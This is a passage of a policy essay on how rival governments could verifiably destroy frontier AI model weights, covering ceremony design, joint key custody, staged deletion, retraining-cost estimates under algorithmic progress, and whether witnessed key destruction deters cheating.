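Suppose two governments each have a model they would be willing to destroy if the other did the same. Each values the present situation at 0 and the destruction of both models at 2. If only one government destroys its model, it loses 10, while the other gains 5 from being the sole owner. Once one government has gone first, the other does better by keeping its model, since 5 is more than 2. Both can foresee this, so neither wants to go first. Nobody appears to have published a solution to this problem for AI models.

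Simultaneous ceremonies would reduce the problem. The two sides could complete the slow steps beforehand, including the inventory of devices and the tests that each HSM holds the right key. A model stays recoverable as long as one working key exists, so they could also destroy most of the backups in advance, alternating between the two countries. The last step would take only a few seconds, and both sides could carry it out on a shared signal with the other's inspectors in the room. An HSM might still fail during that step, whether by accident or deliberately, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand that inspectors could crush it on the spot.

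Joint custody is a simpler solution. If each government already holds a key needed to decrypt the other's model, the order of destruction hardly matters. A government that had destroyed its own model and then saw its rival hesitate could delete the rival's model by destroying its key to that model. In the example above, refusing would no longer gain the rival 5 points, because both models would be deleted anyway. The parties could therefore seal both models first and destroy the keys later. This works only for copies encrypted with the joint keys.

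The parties could also proceed in stages, starting with their oldest models. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. If each side had five models, each worth twice as much as the one before, the first round would put only 3% of the total value at stake (1/31), so a failure would do little damage. The last round would involve 52% (16/31). Staging gives inspectors practice and lets the two sides build some trust, but it leaves the hardest exchange until the end.

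Equal steps may require a larger sacrifice from one country than from the other. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries deleted every model above the same threshold, the United States would give up that lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own proposal. American negotiators might ask for something in return, or insist that China complete each stage slightly earlier.

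### How long would deletion matter?

Deleting a model has less effect if someone can cheaply build another one like it. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. Barnett reports estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, citing work by Ho and colleagues and by Scher. Part of this spread may arise because some estimates count only better algorithms, while higher ones also count savings from better training data or from learning from a stronger model's answers. The broader estimates may be more relevant to deletion, because they better reflect the cost of matching an ability that somebody has already achieved, by whatever means.

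Take again a model that cost $500 million to train with 10^26 FLOP. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, rebuilding the model after t years costs $500 million divided by r^t. The time until a run of C FLOP falls to a threshold of T FLOP is

t = ln(C/T) / ln(r)

The table applies this to two thresholds in the MIRI draft, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require no reporting of training below 10^22 FLOP. The middle row is only for comparison. The costs exclude staff and data, and do not account for any fall in chip prices.

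| Yearly fall in computation | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Falls to 10^24 FLOP after | Falls to 10^22 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $167 million | $56 million | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | $50 million | $5 million | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | $8.3 million | $139,000 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Deletion would delay the legal training of an equivalent model by more than four years at the slowest rate and by little more than one year at the fastest. About a year after that, according to the table, the owner of 16 H100s could train one without telling anyone, since Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

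Governments could slow this down by restricting AI research. Barnett thinks they would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the computation needed to rebuild the model would take more than 11 years to fall to 10^24 FLOP. Governments could also keep lowering the threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts they will have to do. It cites an analyst, Alexander, who considers the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already "structurally obsolete" because developers of open-weight models now achieve strong reasoning with a fraction of the computation that earlier models needed. Each reduction would bring more small computers under inspection, and Barnett warns that limits on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous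 model.

Cheaper retraining also weakens the case for keeping a sealed copy. After five years at the slowest rate, replacing the $500 million model would cost about $2 million. A government leaving the agreement then would hardly need the old weights as insurance, though historians and safety researchers might still want them. The choice between sealing and destroying therefore matters most in the first few years, when a model is most useful to its owner and most dangerous to the owner's rivals.

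### Is a destruction ceremony just theatre?

Sceptics could object that a ceremony shows only what its organisers want to show. A state that had copied the weights a year earlier could read out every serial number and destroy every listed key in front of the world's press, and still have the copy. Worse, the ceremony might persuade other governments to stop looking for copies.

Supporters can reply that a ceremony commits particular people to a precise statement. The US Federal Trade Commission relies on a similar commitment when it orders a company to delete a model. Outsiders can't readily confirm the deletion, so the company has to certify it under penalty of perjury. An executive who could go to prison for signing a false certificate may question the engineers more closely before signing. A list of devices and a named witness for each step also give investigators something specific to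 check if a document or a defector later contradicts the official account.

The value of witnessed key destruction depends on how many people a cheat would need. Suppose a false ceremony required nine people to lie, and each had a 2% chance every year of telling someone. Over ten years, the chance that at least one would talk is 84% (1 − 0.98^90), compared with 18% for one person acting alone. But someone who copied the weights before the ceremony would need no help from the nine witnesses, who could all testify honestly that the keys were gone, so their presence would not make exposure more likely.

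As with auditors, the threat of punishment is much weaker when the cheat is a government. Finke argues that if the parties can't halt one another's AI development, the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a state's reputation. A public ceremony increases that damage because the government can't later claim that it misunderstood its obligations. The parties could add a more concrete penalty by agreeing beforehand that a false declaration releases the other side from its own commitments, but this would do little to help a government that had already destroyed its model.

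It is fair to call the destruction ceremony theatre if the keys and weights were previously handled in private, without records. That criticism is much less fair if inspectors have tracked both from the start, because a cheat would have had to falsify the records at several points before the ceremony. In either case, the certificate should list the keys and devices destroyed and state that it doesn't cover copies made outside the scheme, so that no government treats it as a reason to stop monitoring.
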